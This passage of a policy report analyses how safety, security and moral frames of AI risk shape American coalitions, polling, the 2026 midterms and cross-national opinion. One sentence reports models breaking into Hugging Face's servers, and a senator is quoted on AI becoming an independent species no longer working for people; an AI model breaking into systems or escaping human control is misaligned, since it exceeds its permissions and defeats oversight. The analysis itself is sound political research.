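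A moral campaign could therefore increase support for restricting AI and still reduce support for this licensing bill. Suppose 620 of 1,000 voters support the bill. The campaign persuades another 60 that advanced AI needs restricting, bringing the total to 680. But it also convinces 100 of the 680 that building advanced AI is wrong, and they turn against licensing it, so support for the bill falls to 580.

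The letters to Congress would show an even larger shift against the licence. If 5% of the licence's supporters write, legislators would receive 31 letters in favour before the campaign and 29 after it. If 30% of the 100 newly convinced opponents also write, legislators would receive 30 letters demanding a ban instead, as well as any from the industry's supporters. These numbers are invented, but in general the campaign helps the licence only if it wins over more people than it makes unwilling to accept one.

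A moral message probably wouldn't drive away as many as 100 in 1,000 people. In Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiment, such a message made people only slightly less willing to compromise. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 21% of voters preferred a ban to mandatory standards, but when the choice was between standards and no regulation, only 8% chose no regulation and 14% chose neither. Many of those who wanted a ban would probably have settled for standards. The poll can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish voters who reject both options on principle from those who have no opinion.

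The religious statements suggest that the answer also depends on which moral argument people have accepted. The leaders in Rome set conditions for superintelligence, so a licence that required proof of safety and public consent might satisfy them, but one that required only a test for hacking ability would not. The two evangelical pastors distinguished useful tools from machines that nobody can control, and a licensing system could make the same distinction. Both groups used strong moral language but still said, more or less, what would change their minds.

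Objections to AI as idolatry are harder to accommodate, because no safety test could make idolatry acceptable. A Vatican document of January 2025, which Perrigo quotes, describes substituting a human artifact for God as idolatry. But the document objects to how people regard AI, so a believer could agree with it and still support licensing AI systems, just as a believer may think greed is a sin and support bank regulation.

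Supporters of the justice frame might have another objection, that a licence would protect the powerful firms blamed in the FrameWorks messages if only a few rich companies could afford the tests. These supporters might accept the licence if the tests covered discrimination and outsiders could see the results. People concerned mainly about children would have less reason to object to the licence, but also less reason to fight for it, because it wouldn't stop a chatbot from befriending a lonely teenager.

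The bill's sponsors could also change how they describe it. "Companies may build advanced AI if they pass these tests" and "nobody may build advanced AI unless they pass these tests" have the same legal effect, just as Tversky and Kahneman described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. The second version starts from a prohibition, so a person who thinks building advanced AI is generally wrong might find it easier to support. An inexpensive experiment could test this by giving both versions to people who had already said they would oppose advanced AI whatever its benefits.

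Refusing to compromise can produce a better law. If the bill has 62 votes in the Senate and needs 60, three senators who credibly threaten to vote against it can demand stricter tests. The threat works only if the other supporters would rather accept stricter tests than lose the bill, and if the three would then vote for the improved version. Senators whose voters think any licence is wrong may not be able to promise to do so.

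## Which American coalitions formed, and whether frames explain them

By late 2026, American donors, campaigners and politicians had formed the groups that would fight over whether to require a licence to build advanced AI, though no senator had yet had to vote on the question. Members of rival groups had already worked together on smaller questions, which gives some evidence about whether people who prefer different frames can belong to the same coalition.

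### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides American AI politics into six groups by their beliefs, funding and positions. The frames below are an interpretation, since the guide doesn't sort the groups by frame. The row on AI Ethics also draws on the civil rights groups' campaigns. The last two rows are rougher because those factions spent none of their own money on the elections and left less of a record.

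| Faction | Usual frame | What it wants | Allies it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Security, as a race with China, plus a promise of abundance | One federal law that overrides state laws, and light regulation | Candidates in both parties |
| AI Safety | Safety | Binding rules for frontier developers | Candidates in both parties, and some AI companies |
| AI Ethics | Moral, as justice | Audits and protection from discrimination | Civil rights groups, and religious leaders on state laws |
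| AI Populists | Moral, as a fight over who controls AI | An end to the industry's political influence | Unions and Democrats, and MAGA Populists on data centres |
| MAGA Populists | Moral, as ordinary people against Big Tech | Limits on data centres and technology companies | AI Populists on data centres, and sometimes AI Safety |
| Pragmatists | Whatever helps a bill pass | Workable bill text | Legislators who will negotiate |

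The faction that talks most about China is also the most opposed to rules. The misuse version of the security frame has supporters in several factions, but no faction seems to have formed around it.

People who track campaign money often count AI Safety and AI Populist groups together as "pro-safety", but Gage objects that the label hides what they believe. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology. If a single company built a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners, the populists' main fear would have come true, but not the safety faction's.

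The safety faction is also divided over money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the faction's main election groups. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that supplied many early campaigners on AI risk, is now too entangled with the industry to stop it and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. If that view spreads, some members could leave the faction because Anthropic is its largest donor.

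Some politicians fit more than one group. Josh Hawley has cited researchers' estimates of human extinction risk in one setting and defended workers against AI in another, so he could belong to either the safety faction or the MAGA Populists.

### Three alliances

The broadest alliance has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. The vote exaggerates the alliance's strength, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would fail. The religious leaders who wrote to Congress that November, from conservatives to racial justice campaigners, are a better guide to who belongs to the alliance.

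They agreed on what Congress shouldn't do. Someone who believes in local government would object to an override even if the federal law were excellent. A safety campaigner might gladly accept one in return for binding tests of frontier models, since a national law would cover every developer. A parents' group might want strong protection for children in return. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, seemed to reject such a trade when she told Axios that parents would not accept a good Kids Online Safety Act "for a bad AI law". Other members might accept, and an opponent would probably try to split them by offering such a deal.

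The alliance also doesn't seem to rest on a public preference for state rules. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the spring of 2026 whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, 52% of respondents chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third weren't sure. Support for the states was 15% among both Democrats and Republicans. An earlier Fox News poll, described by Balara (2025), also found little agreement on who should regulate AI. People may defend state laws mainly because there are no federal ones.

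A more varied alliance gathered around the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the Future of Life Institute planned for September 15, 2026. According to Axios' preview, the speakers and supporters included Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont; Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and a leading voice in the MAGA movement; and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and then left Anthropic over safety fears. The institute's declaration calls for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. These principles are so broad that hardly anyone had to compromise to endorse them.

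The participants had different reasons. Coxon feared the technology itself. Bannon accused "oligarchs" of lying about its dangers and putting "the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Garcia wanted Congress to protect children. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, hoped Democrats would promise to make safety as important as innovation, win the election partly because of that promise, and then act on it. An archbishop and an evangelical leader were also due to speak.

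They might split over Weingarten's plan, because Bannon doesn't want to help Democrats win. They might also split over how to treat the companies. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on protecting students' data. But her union also helps fund Guardrails Alliance, an AI Populist group that wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". A campaigner can support both, but not every ally will. The declaration's call to avoid concentrated power could also divide members if they have to decide whether a federal agency should be able to shut down an AI system, because that would concentrate power too.

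The alliance against local data centres may have had the most voters behind it, and its members may have had the least in common beyond not wanting a particular building nearby. Lange (2026) noted in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that some neighbours objected to noise. Others objected to rising electricity bills. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize AI's environmental harm, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press, so some Democrats had a further objection that many of their Republican neighbours would not share.

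Companies or politicians could therefore break up this alliance by resolving its members' complaints separately. In September the House passed a bill on data centres' electricity costs that did nothing about the larger dangers researchers had described. A company that paid for its own power and built far from houses would satisfy many neighbours, but not people who want fewer powerful AI models. Local refusals don't help those people much either, since a project rejected by one county can move to another.

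### The partisan gap before September

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). By June 2025, about half of each party said so.

A Republican had replaced a Democrat as president in the meantime, which may explain some of the change. In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. People seem to judge regulation partly by who would do it. But the president's party can't explain everything, because Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic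 president.

Partisan gaps on AI regulation can look much larger when a question names politicians. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the center's spring survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. When the same people were asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. The Harris-Trump gap was smaller on AI regulation than on any of the other seven issues, and it reached 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

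The questions differ in more than the names, so the extra 41 points don't measure the effect of party cues. But they suggest the issue could quickly divide the parties if voters came to see it as a choice between two leaders.

### The "hoax" remark

On September 14, 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". His post of September 19, described in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026), was a very clear party cue. It listed the campaign against AI among the hoaxes of the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and said the campaign had begun with an attack on data centres.

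If Republicans take their views on AI from the president, their concern should have fallen over the next few weeks. A good test would be to ask members of both parties the same question before and after the remark, with no other big news in between. None of the polls from that period meets those conditions.

The closest match comes from two pollsters. YouGov (2026) asked at the end of May whether AI was advancing too quickly, and had new figures in July. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results.

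| Poll | Democrats saying "too quickly" | Republicans saying "too quickly" | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 29 to June 1 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, September 24 to 28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The gap widened by 10 points after July, but this is weak evidence of a successful party cue because most of the widening came from Democrats, who became more worried. Republicans changed by only 2 points over that period, which could easily be chance. Their larger fall, of 10 points, came before the remark.

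Perhaps Democrats reacted against Trump, much as Merkley and Stecula think Republicans reacted against Democratic leaders on climate change. The change of pollster or the news could also explain the rise. In the first half of September, Coxon left Anthropic, another Anthropic scientist put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and leaders of major AI companies endorsed a slowdown. Democrats may have found this news more alarming than Republicans did.

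Reuters and Ipsos did ask one question twice with the same wording. Lange reports that the share of adults who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. In polls of this size, a 3-point change could be due to chance. The article also doesn't break down the answers by party, so a rise among Democrats could be hiding a fall among Republicans.

The Pew and Annenberg figures predate the remark. In Annenberg's summer survey, the shares who said the government had done too little had risen slightly, to 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. In October, Reuters and Ipsos found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Comparing the two surveys can't show whether Republicans ignored the president, because the questions were different.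 Someone can think the government has done too little so far and still dislike the stricter rules on offer.

The later polls can show how many Republicans disagreed with Trump after hearing from him, or at least after having the chance to. In *Trump and AI*, a poll taken on September 15 and 16, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% weren't sure. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought his administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

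YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. Republican support for regulation may therefore be widespread but weak, and a more consistent message from the party might still reduce it.

The message was inconsistent. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina agreed with Tillis, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned colleagues not to be "cavalier". Senator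 John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "the Terminator risk", that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress had a legitimate role in regulation.

House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president's hoax claim by narrowing it to the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. A Republican voter could accept this narrower claim and still want tests for hacking or bioweapons.

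A dozen or so lawmakers is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those who agreed with Trump may have avoided the reporters. But the dissenters matter for the test because voters heard Republican leaders on both sides, whereas in the COVID-19 experiments Republican leaders influenced Republican voters by endorsing the vaccine. Cramer's comment also suggests that some lawmakers were following their voters rather than leading them.

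Trump's position then became less clear. The September 19 post also promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar. About two weeks later, Trump said several major developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. By October, Republicans could agree with the president and still support some safety measures, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if Republican leaders united against AI rules. It does show that most Republicans still supported regulation after one sharp remark from the president.

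### The midterms

Gage counted $72.3 million in spending on the 2026 midterms by AI-focused super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Tech Right groups spent $27.9 million, and AI Safety and AI Populist groups together spent $44.4 million. These figures and the results below were current on November 6, when a few races remained undecided.

The Tech Right's main network, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The safety faction's network was Public First. Both networks supported Democratic and Republican candidates through separate groups. A smaller industry group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans.

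Gage names the following winners and losers in the general election.

| Who backed them | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network (AI Safety) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future network (Tech Right) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future (allied with the Tech Right) | None | 0 won, 3 lost |

Party was clearly a better guide than factional backing to which candidates in the table won. A prediction that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 15 of the 16 candidates, missing only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. A prediction that candidates backed by the safety faction would win and those backed by the industry would lose would have been right about 11. The exact counts aren't important, because the table omits Leading the Future's wins in safe seats, which Gage doesn't name.

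The clearest comparison is Florida's 25th district, where the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and the safety network backed the Republican, Scott Singer.

The AI Populists' record looks perfect. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the total was ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

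Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave, in which the party flipped more than 40 House seats. In a hypothetical race, a Republican won the last election by 4 points. A national swing then moves the margin 8 points toward the Democrats, and advertisements about AI move it one more point. The Republican loses by 5 points, and the group that paid for the advertisements counts a success, even though the Republican would have lost by 4 points without them.

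A group that picks vulnerable opponents in such a year can have a perfect record without changing the result of any race. Its advertisements could also have a real effect that goes unnoticed, if they gain a point or two for candidates who still lose. And a super PAC formed to influence AI policy doesn't have to mention AI in its advertisements, so even proof that they changed votes wouldn't show that a particular framing of AI risk had any effect.

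The Democratic wave explains two of the results less well. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat opposed by Guardrails Alliance, lost in a good year for Democrats. The second result points the other way. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who later joined the list of speakers for the "pro-human" event, lost a June congressional primary that had centred on AI safety. A Democratic wave can't explain that loss, because a primary is a contest within one party. Two races are far too few to show whether campaigning on AI helps.

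In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests the issue had become more salient, but voters can call any number of issues major, and the question didn't distinguish fear of extinction from anger about a local building site. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who takes AI risk very seriously, thought in October that AI was not most Americans' main concern and that it shouldn't be.

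The local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence, because people voted on data centres themselves. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. A Democratic wave doesn't explain this as easily. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area and 19% supported them. Among people with an opinion, about 74% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats were opposed. If they had all voted that way, the industry would have lost even in a town without any Democrats.

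But opponents probably put these questions on the ballot where they expected to win, and almost half of the measures were in Ohio. The ballots also didn't record voters' reasons, so the results don't distinguish people who wanted to slow the race to superintelligence from people who wanted less noise on their street.

### Rival explanations

A frame explains an alliance only if some members joined because of it and would have stayed out if campaigners had described the problem differently. In all three alliances, people gave such different reasons that no single frame could have recruited everyone. Each faction's frame may have recruited its own members, but they could also have joined for reasons that had little to do with frames.

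Material interests explain a good deal of the opposition to data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country didn't change significantly. Heavy AI users opposed local data centres almost as often as people who never used AI (60% versus 64%). Both results are consistent with residents thinking about their bills and surroundings rather than the dangers of AI in general.

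Jobs give people another common interest. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June poll in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about jobs in their household. Democrats are more likely to be college graduates, whose office work AI may threaten first, so part of the partisan gap could come from people's occupations rather than their parties' messages.

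Interests are a weaker explanation for the wish to control AI, since people's electricity bills don't depend on such control. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

Distrust of technology companies could unite these people even if they don't agree about AI. Lange reports that 73% of respondents in the September poll worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Someone who thinks the companies are greedy will favour restrictions whether the stated reason is children, China or extinction. Bannon's attack on "oligarchs" would have worked almost as well at an event about social media.

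But the same distrust makes it harder to create laws, because someone has to enforce them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. The Washington Times (2026) reported similar distrust in an NBC News survey that March. When Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, 51% chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans, but these figures make both parties seem more trusted than they are.

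Party cues can't easily explain why the alliances crossed party lines, but weak cues may have allowed it. Republican politicians could join because their party had no settled position and their voters mostly favoured rules. That could change if Democrats adopt the AI Populists' strategy of becoming the party that stands up to the industry. The strategy might help Democrats win elections but make it harder to get Republican votes for a testing law.

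Visible incidents are the hardest explanation to test. Annenberg's summer interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, so the announcement can't have caused the earlier rise in opposition to data centres. Lange's figures for August and September both come from after the announcement, so they don't show how much it changed people's minds. Incidents may have mattered more to politicians. When Senator Tillis rejected the president's claim, he argued that people should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen.

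A pollster could separate some of these explanations by going back to people who oppose a local data centre and addressing a different objection with each group. The pollster would tell one group that the company will pay for its own power and reduce the town's electricity bills, another that independent inspectors will check the company's promises, and a third that the company will train no frontier models there. If most of the first group changed their minds, campaigners for frontier AI rules would have fewer allies than the ballots suggest.

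## Whether the same frames work in different countries

Nearly all the experiments and alliances described so far are American. A message that works in the United States may fail in other countries if it depends on American conditions, such as the two-party system or the rivalry with China. It may also be hard to translate.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers can contrast AI safety with AI security because they have a word for each. The usual Chinese word for both is *anquan*, and the usual German word is *Sicherheit*. French *sécurité*, Spanish *seguridad* and Swedish *säkerhet* are similarly broad. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, critics saw a change of purpose, but a literal German or Chinese translation of the name would not have changed.

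Sheehan (2024) warns in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Chinese term *anquan* can refer to catastrophic risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models or control over politically sensitive content. Some analysts write "safety/security" rather than choose one.

Official Chinese texts use the word in several of these ways. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (reproduced in Chinese by Secrss) uses *anquan* for the security that countries should seek together, and *anquanxing* (roughly, "*anquan*-ness") for a quality that AI technology should have more of. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* by the state research academy CAICT, compares AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*. A translator would normally call the older fields "security" but might well call the new one "safety", and English readers would then miss the connection.

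In September 2024, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a framework in Chinese and English. The committee's English title used the word "safety" (*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, 2024), but the Xinhua report on the Chinese government's English website used "security" in its headline (*China releases security governance framework concerning AI*, 2024).

China's AI Safety Governance Framework could also be called a security framework, because its list of "safety risks" includes unreliable answers, help with biological weapons, threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that cut off supplies of chips. It also lists the risk of AI trying to seize control from humans, but under "ethical risks", alongside discrimination. An American campaigner would recognize parts of the safety, security and moral frames, but not the way the framework classifies the risks.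 Version 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed, also covers content control and loss of human control.

Countries can easily agree on the word "safety" without agreeing on its meaning. A Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists more than 30 safety risks. Some, such as biased algorithms, would be familiar anywhere, but the standard also has guidelines on how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

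The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, but context often makes the meaning clear. In July 2024, Chinese Communist Party leaders called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a list that also covered food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety. Sheehan concluded that they meant large-scale threats to the public rather than the content chatbots produce.

The Chinese word *anquan* can also help people who oppose slowing down. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that uses the word, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." People can therefore argue for speed with the same word that a campaigner would use to argue for tests.

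European laws have a milder version of the problem. The German text of the EU's AI Act uses *Sicherheit* both for the safety that the law protects, along with health and fundamental rights, and for the national security that it leaves to member states. A German reader will still notice the difference between an article about a failed test and one about Russian hackers, so the frames can survive translation. The difference is easiest to lose in slogans, names and short survey questions, which give readers little context beyond the word itself.

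### What people in seven countries chose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. One choice looked like this:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
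|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Its developers would be | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| It would apply at the | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, distrust companies or dislike international rules, and a single answer can't show which. But each participant made nine choices, and a computer assigned each proposal's features at random. Safety proposals therefore came about equally often with government or company rules, and with national or international ones. If people chose safety proposals more often, it must be because of safety.

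They did, by 12.5 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. This understates how often safety won a direct contest, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, and purpose couldn't affect those choices. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the proposals differed on purpose, then

0.57 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = 0.125

which makes *p* about 61%. People also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by 2.9 points each.

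The table gives the preferences in each country in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk means the result was not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
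| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Preferences differed widely between countries, which the overall averages don't show. British participants cared far more about safety than about who made the rules, while Chinese participants cared mostly about who made them. The researchers estimate that Americans would choose a government-led, international safety proposal 60% of the time and a government-led, national innovation proposal 43% of the time. For Chinese participants, the estimates are 54% for the safety proposal and 57% for the innovation proposal.

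Preferences also depended on what AI was used for. Participants made three choices each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, and about 2 points for the other two. The preference for safety was similar for all three.

People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety 8.5 points less strongly than people with none of these. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that officials share their voters' priorities. Left-right ideology made little difference. The researchers measured ideology by views on incomes, ownership and welfare, not by party, so this result is consistent with the partisan gaps in American polls.

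The experiment doesn't show that campaigners should use a safety frame in Britain and Germany and a different one in China, because it changed the policy. A framing experiment keeps the policy the same and changes the reason given for it. Someone may want rules that protect people and still find an argument about foreign hackers the best reason to pass them. Germans already prefer safety, so they might learn nothing new from a message about it.

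"People's safety" also covered more than accidents or loss of control. Before choosing, participants read about job losses, biased policing and an arms race, and none of the choices was about testing frontier models. The researchers had the questionnaire professionally translated but published only the English version. If the Chinese version used *anquan*, some participants may have thought of public order or national security, which would make the low Chinese figure hard to compare with the British one.

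### Worry and support for rules

Participants in the same survey rated their agreement that AI needs regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average agreement was highest in China (5.59), followed by the United Kingdom (5.54) and the United States (5.40), and lowest in India (4.77). Yet Chinese participants were also the most optimistic about AI.

This is odd, because within countries, people who saw AI as a risk supported regulation more than people who saw it as an opportunity, by about 0.6 points after adjusting for other differences. The researchers think Chinese participants tend to give higher ratings in general, which could explain part of the high average. That tendency wouldn't explain their strong preference for government authority, which was measured by choices rather than ratings. Perhaps many Chinese people see regulation as a normal part of developing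 a technology, or perhaps some hesitated to tell a pollster that the government should leave companies alone.

Countries where more people worry about AI don't always have more support for regulating it. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) compares how many members of Generation Z (born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s) called AI's dangers "very serious" in 33 countries in 2025. The United States and India had the highest share, at 40%. Britain was at 30%, and China was far below the United States. India therefore had some of the most worried young people but the weakest support for regulation in the seven-country survey, while China had the opposite combination. The surveys covered different age groups, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it undermines the idea that the West is worried about AI and Asia isn't.

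In the American experiments, campaigners tried to increase support for AI rules by making people more worried about AI. That may be unnecessary in China, where many people seem to want rules without being very worried, and it may not be enough in India.

### Who might act in Europe and the United States

Support for rules does little for a campaign if people don't care much about the subject. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

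*On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic Foundation's announcement of the same survey, made a public revolt sound imminent. It argued that AI was about to become a mainstream concern because people expected it to worsen almost everything else they cared about. Sixty percent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment, and people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. Both accounts could be right, since a voter can rank AI low as an issue and still worry about what it will do to a daughter's job prospects.

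To find people who might act, the researchers asked participants to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. A computer sorted the participants into 20 groups with similar answers. The researchers then picked five groups that were unusually concerned about AI or exposed to it at work, and more likely than most people to take civic action. They called these groups Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

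Trippenbach and colleagues thought two of the groups were especially promising. The Tech-Positive Urbanites, about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically and join protests more often than average. Most have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as other people to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The Guardians, about 31 million people, are older, richer and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs than about future generations, climate change and AI decisions in warfare, and 60% think there is too little AI regulation.

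The two groups might respond to different arguments, since one fears for its own work and the other for society. But the survey measured attitudes, not reactions to messages, and the researchers tested messages only on Americans. They also pooled respondents from all five countries to form the groups, so a group could be common in Poland and rare in France. The announcement gives only one difference between countries, but it is a reason for caution. Half of Americans but only 37% of French people said a partner's deep romantic or emotional relationship with an AI would be the same as infidelity. A campaign about AI companions might therefore stir stronger feelings in the United States than in France.

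AI may have become more salient since then. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm unconnected to the American campaign group Public First Action. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. The survey didn't include China. It also asked about the future, while Seismic asked about important problems in general, so some of the apparent rise could come from the different questions.

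A Swedish follow-up to Seismic's survey has a similar problem. In June 2026, the think tank Futurion (2026) found Swedes more negative about AI's effects than people in the five countries had been a year earlier, but we can't tell from the two surveys whether Swedes are unusually pessimistic or whether everyone had become more pessimistic by 2026. Swedes were especially pessimistic about disinformation and unemployment, and they also expected AI to worsen war, terrorism and crime. They therefore already connect AI with subjects that suit a safety, security or economic argument.

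### How climate messages travelled

In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested the same 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policies the most, by 2.6%. A message designed to provoke negative emotions made people 12.1% more willing to share information about climate change on social media.

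None of the 11 messages led people to do more of a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and several led them to do less. The messages' effects were small and mostly limited to people who weren't sceptical about climate change. One message appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, the values that American researchers had hoped would win over conservatives, but it wasn't the most effective on any outcome.

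A frightening message about AI might therefore spread widely without winning much support for a law. That would still help a campaign whose main problem is that few people are paying attention to the issue, but the number of shares wouldn't measure how many people the message had persuaded.

The averages across 63 countries could also hide messages that worked in some places and failed in others. Katherine Mason, Vlasceanu and John Jost (2024) looked for this in one of the 11, which presented climate action as patriotic and necessary to preserve the nation's way of life. In the United States, it increased belief in climate change, support for policies and willingness to share information, among liberals as well as conservatives. Across all 63 countries, it had small positive effects, but it was moderately successful in Brazil, France and Israel and backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia.

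These results are easy to explain, but it would have been almost as easy to explain the message backfiring in France and succeeding in Germany. Possible reasons for the actual results are that many Germans distrust patriotic appeals because of their country's history, Belgians disagree about what their nation is, and the Russian way of life depends heavily on selling oil and gas.

The samples were also too small for much confidence about individual countries. The megastudy had an average of about 940 participants per country. Dividing them among 11 messages and a control group leaves about 79 people in each, so chance could move a country's estimated effect by

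1.96 × √(2/79) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

in either direction. That is about four times the average effect in the American climate meta-analysis. Some countries had larger samples, so their estimates are better than this. But with three outcomes in 63 countries, about five results would look like significant backfire even if the message had no effect anywhere.

The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that a patriotic message will work abroad, but it is weaker evidence that one would fail in Germany in particular. The most similar AI argument is the race with China, which appeals to national pride and a national way of life. That argument may work even less well abroad, because few countries have a lead in AI to defend, and in China it would need a different rival.

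### An experiment that could compare the frames

None of the international AI surveys above randomly assigned people to read a safety, security or moral frame. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment on the arms race took place only in the United States. One of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included Britain, but it compared extinction with present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that researchers still needed to test alternative framings of AI risk in controlled studies and do comparative research in poorer countries.

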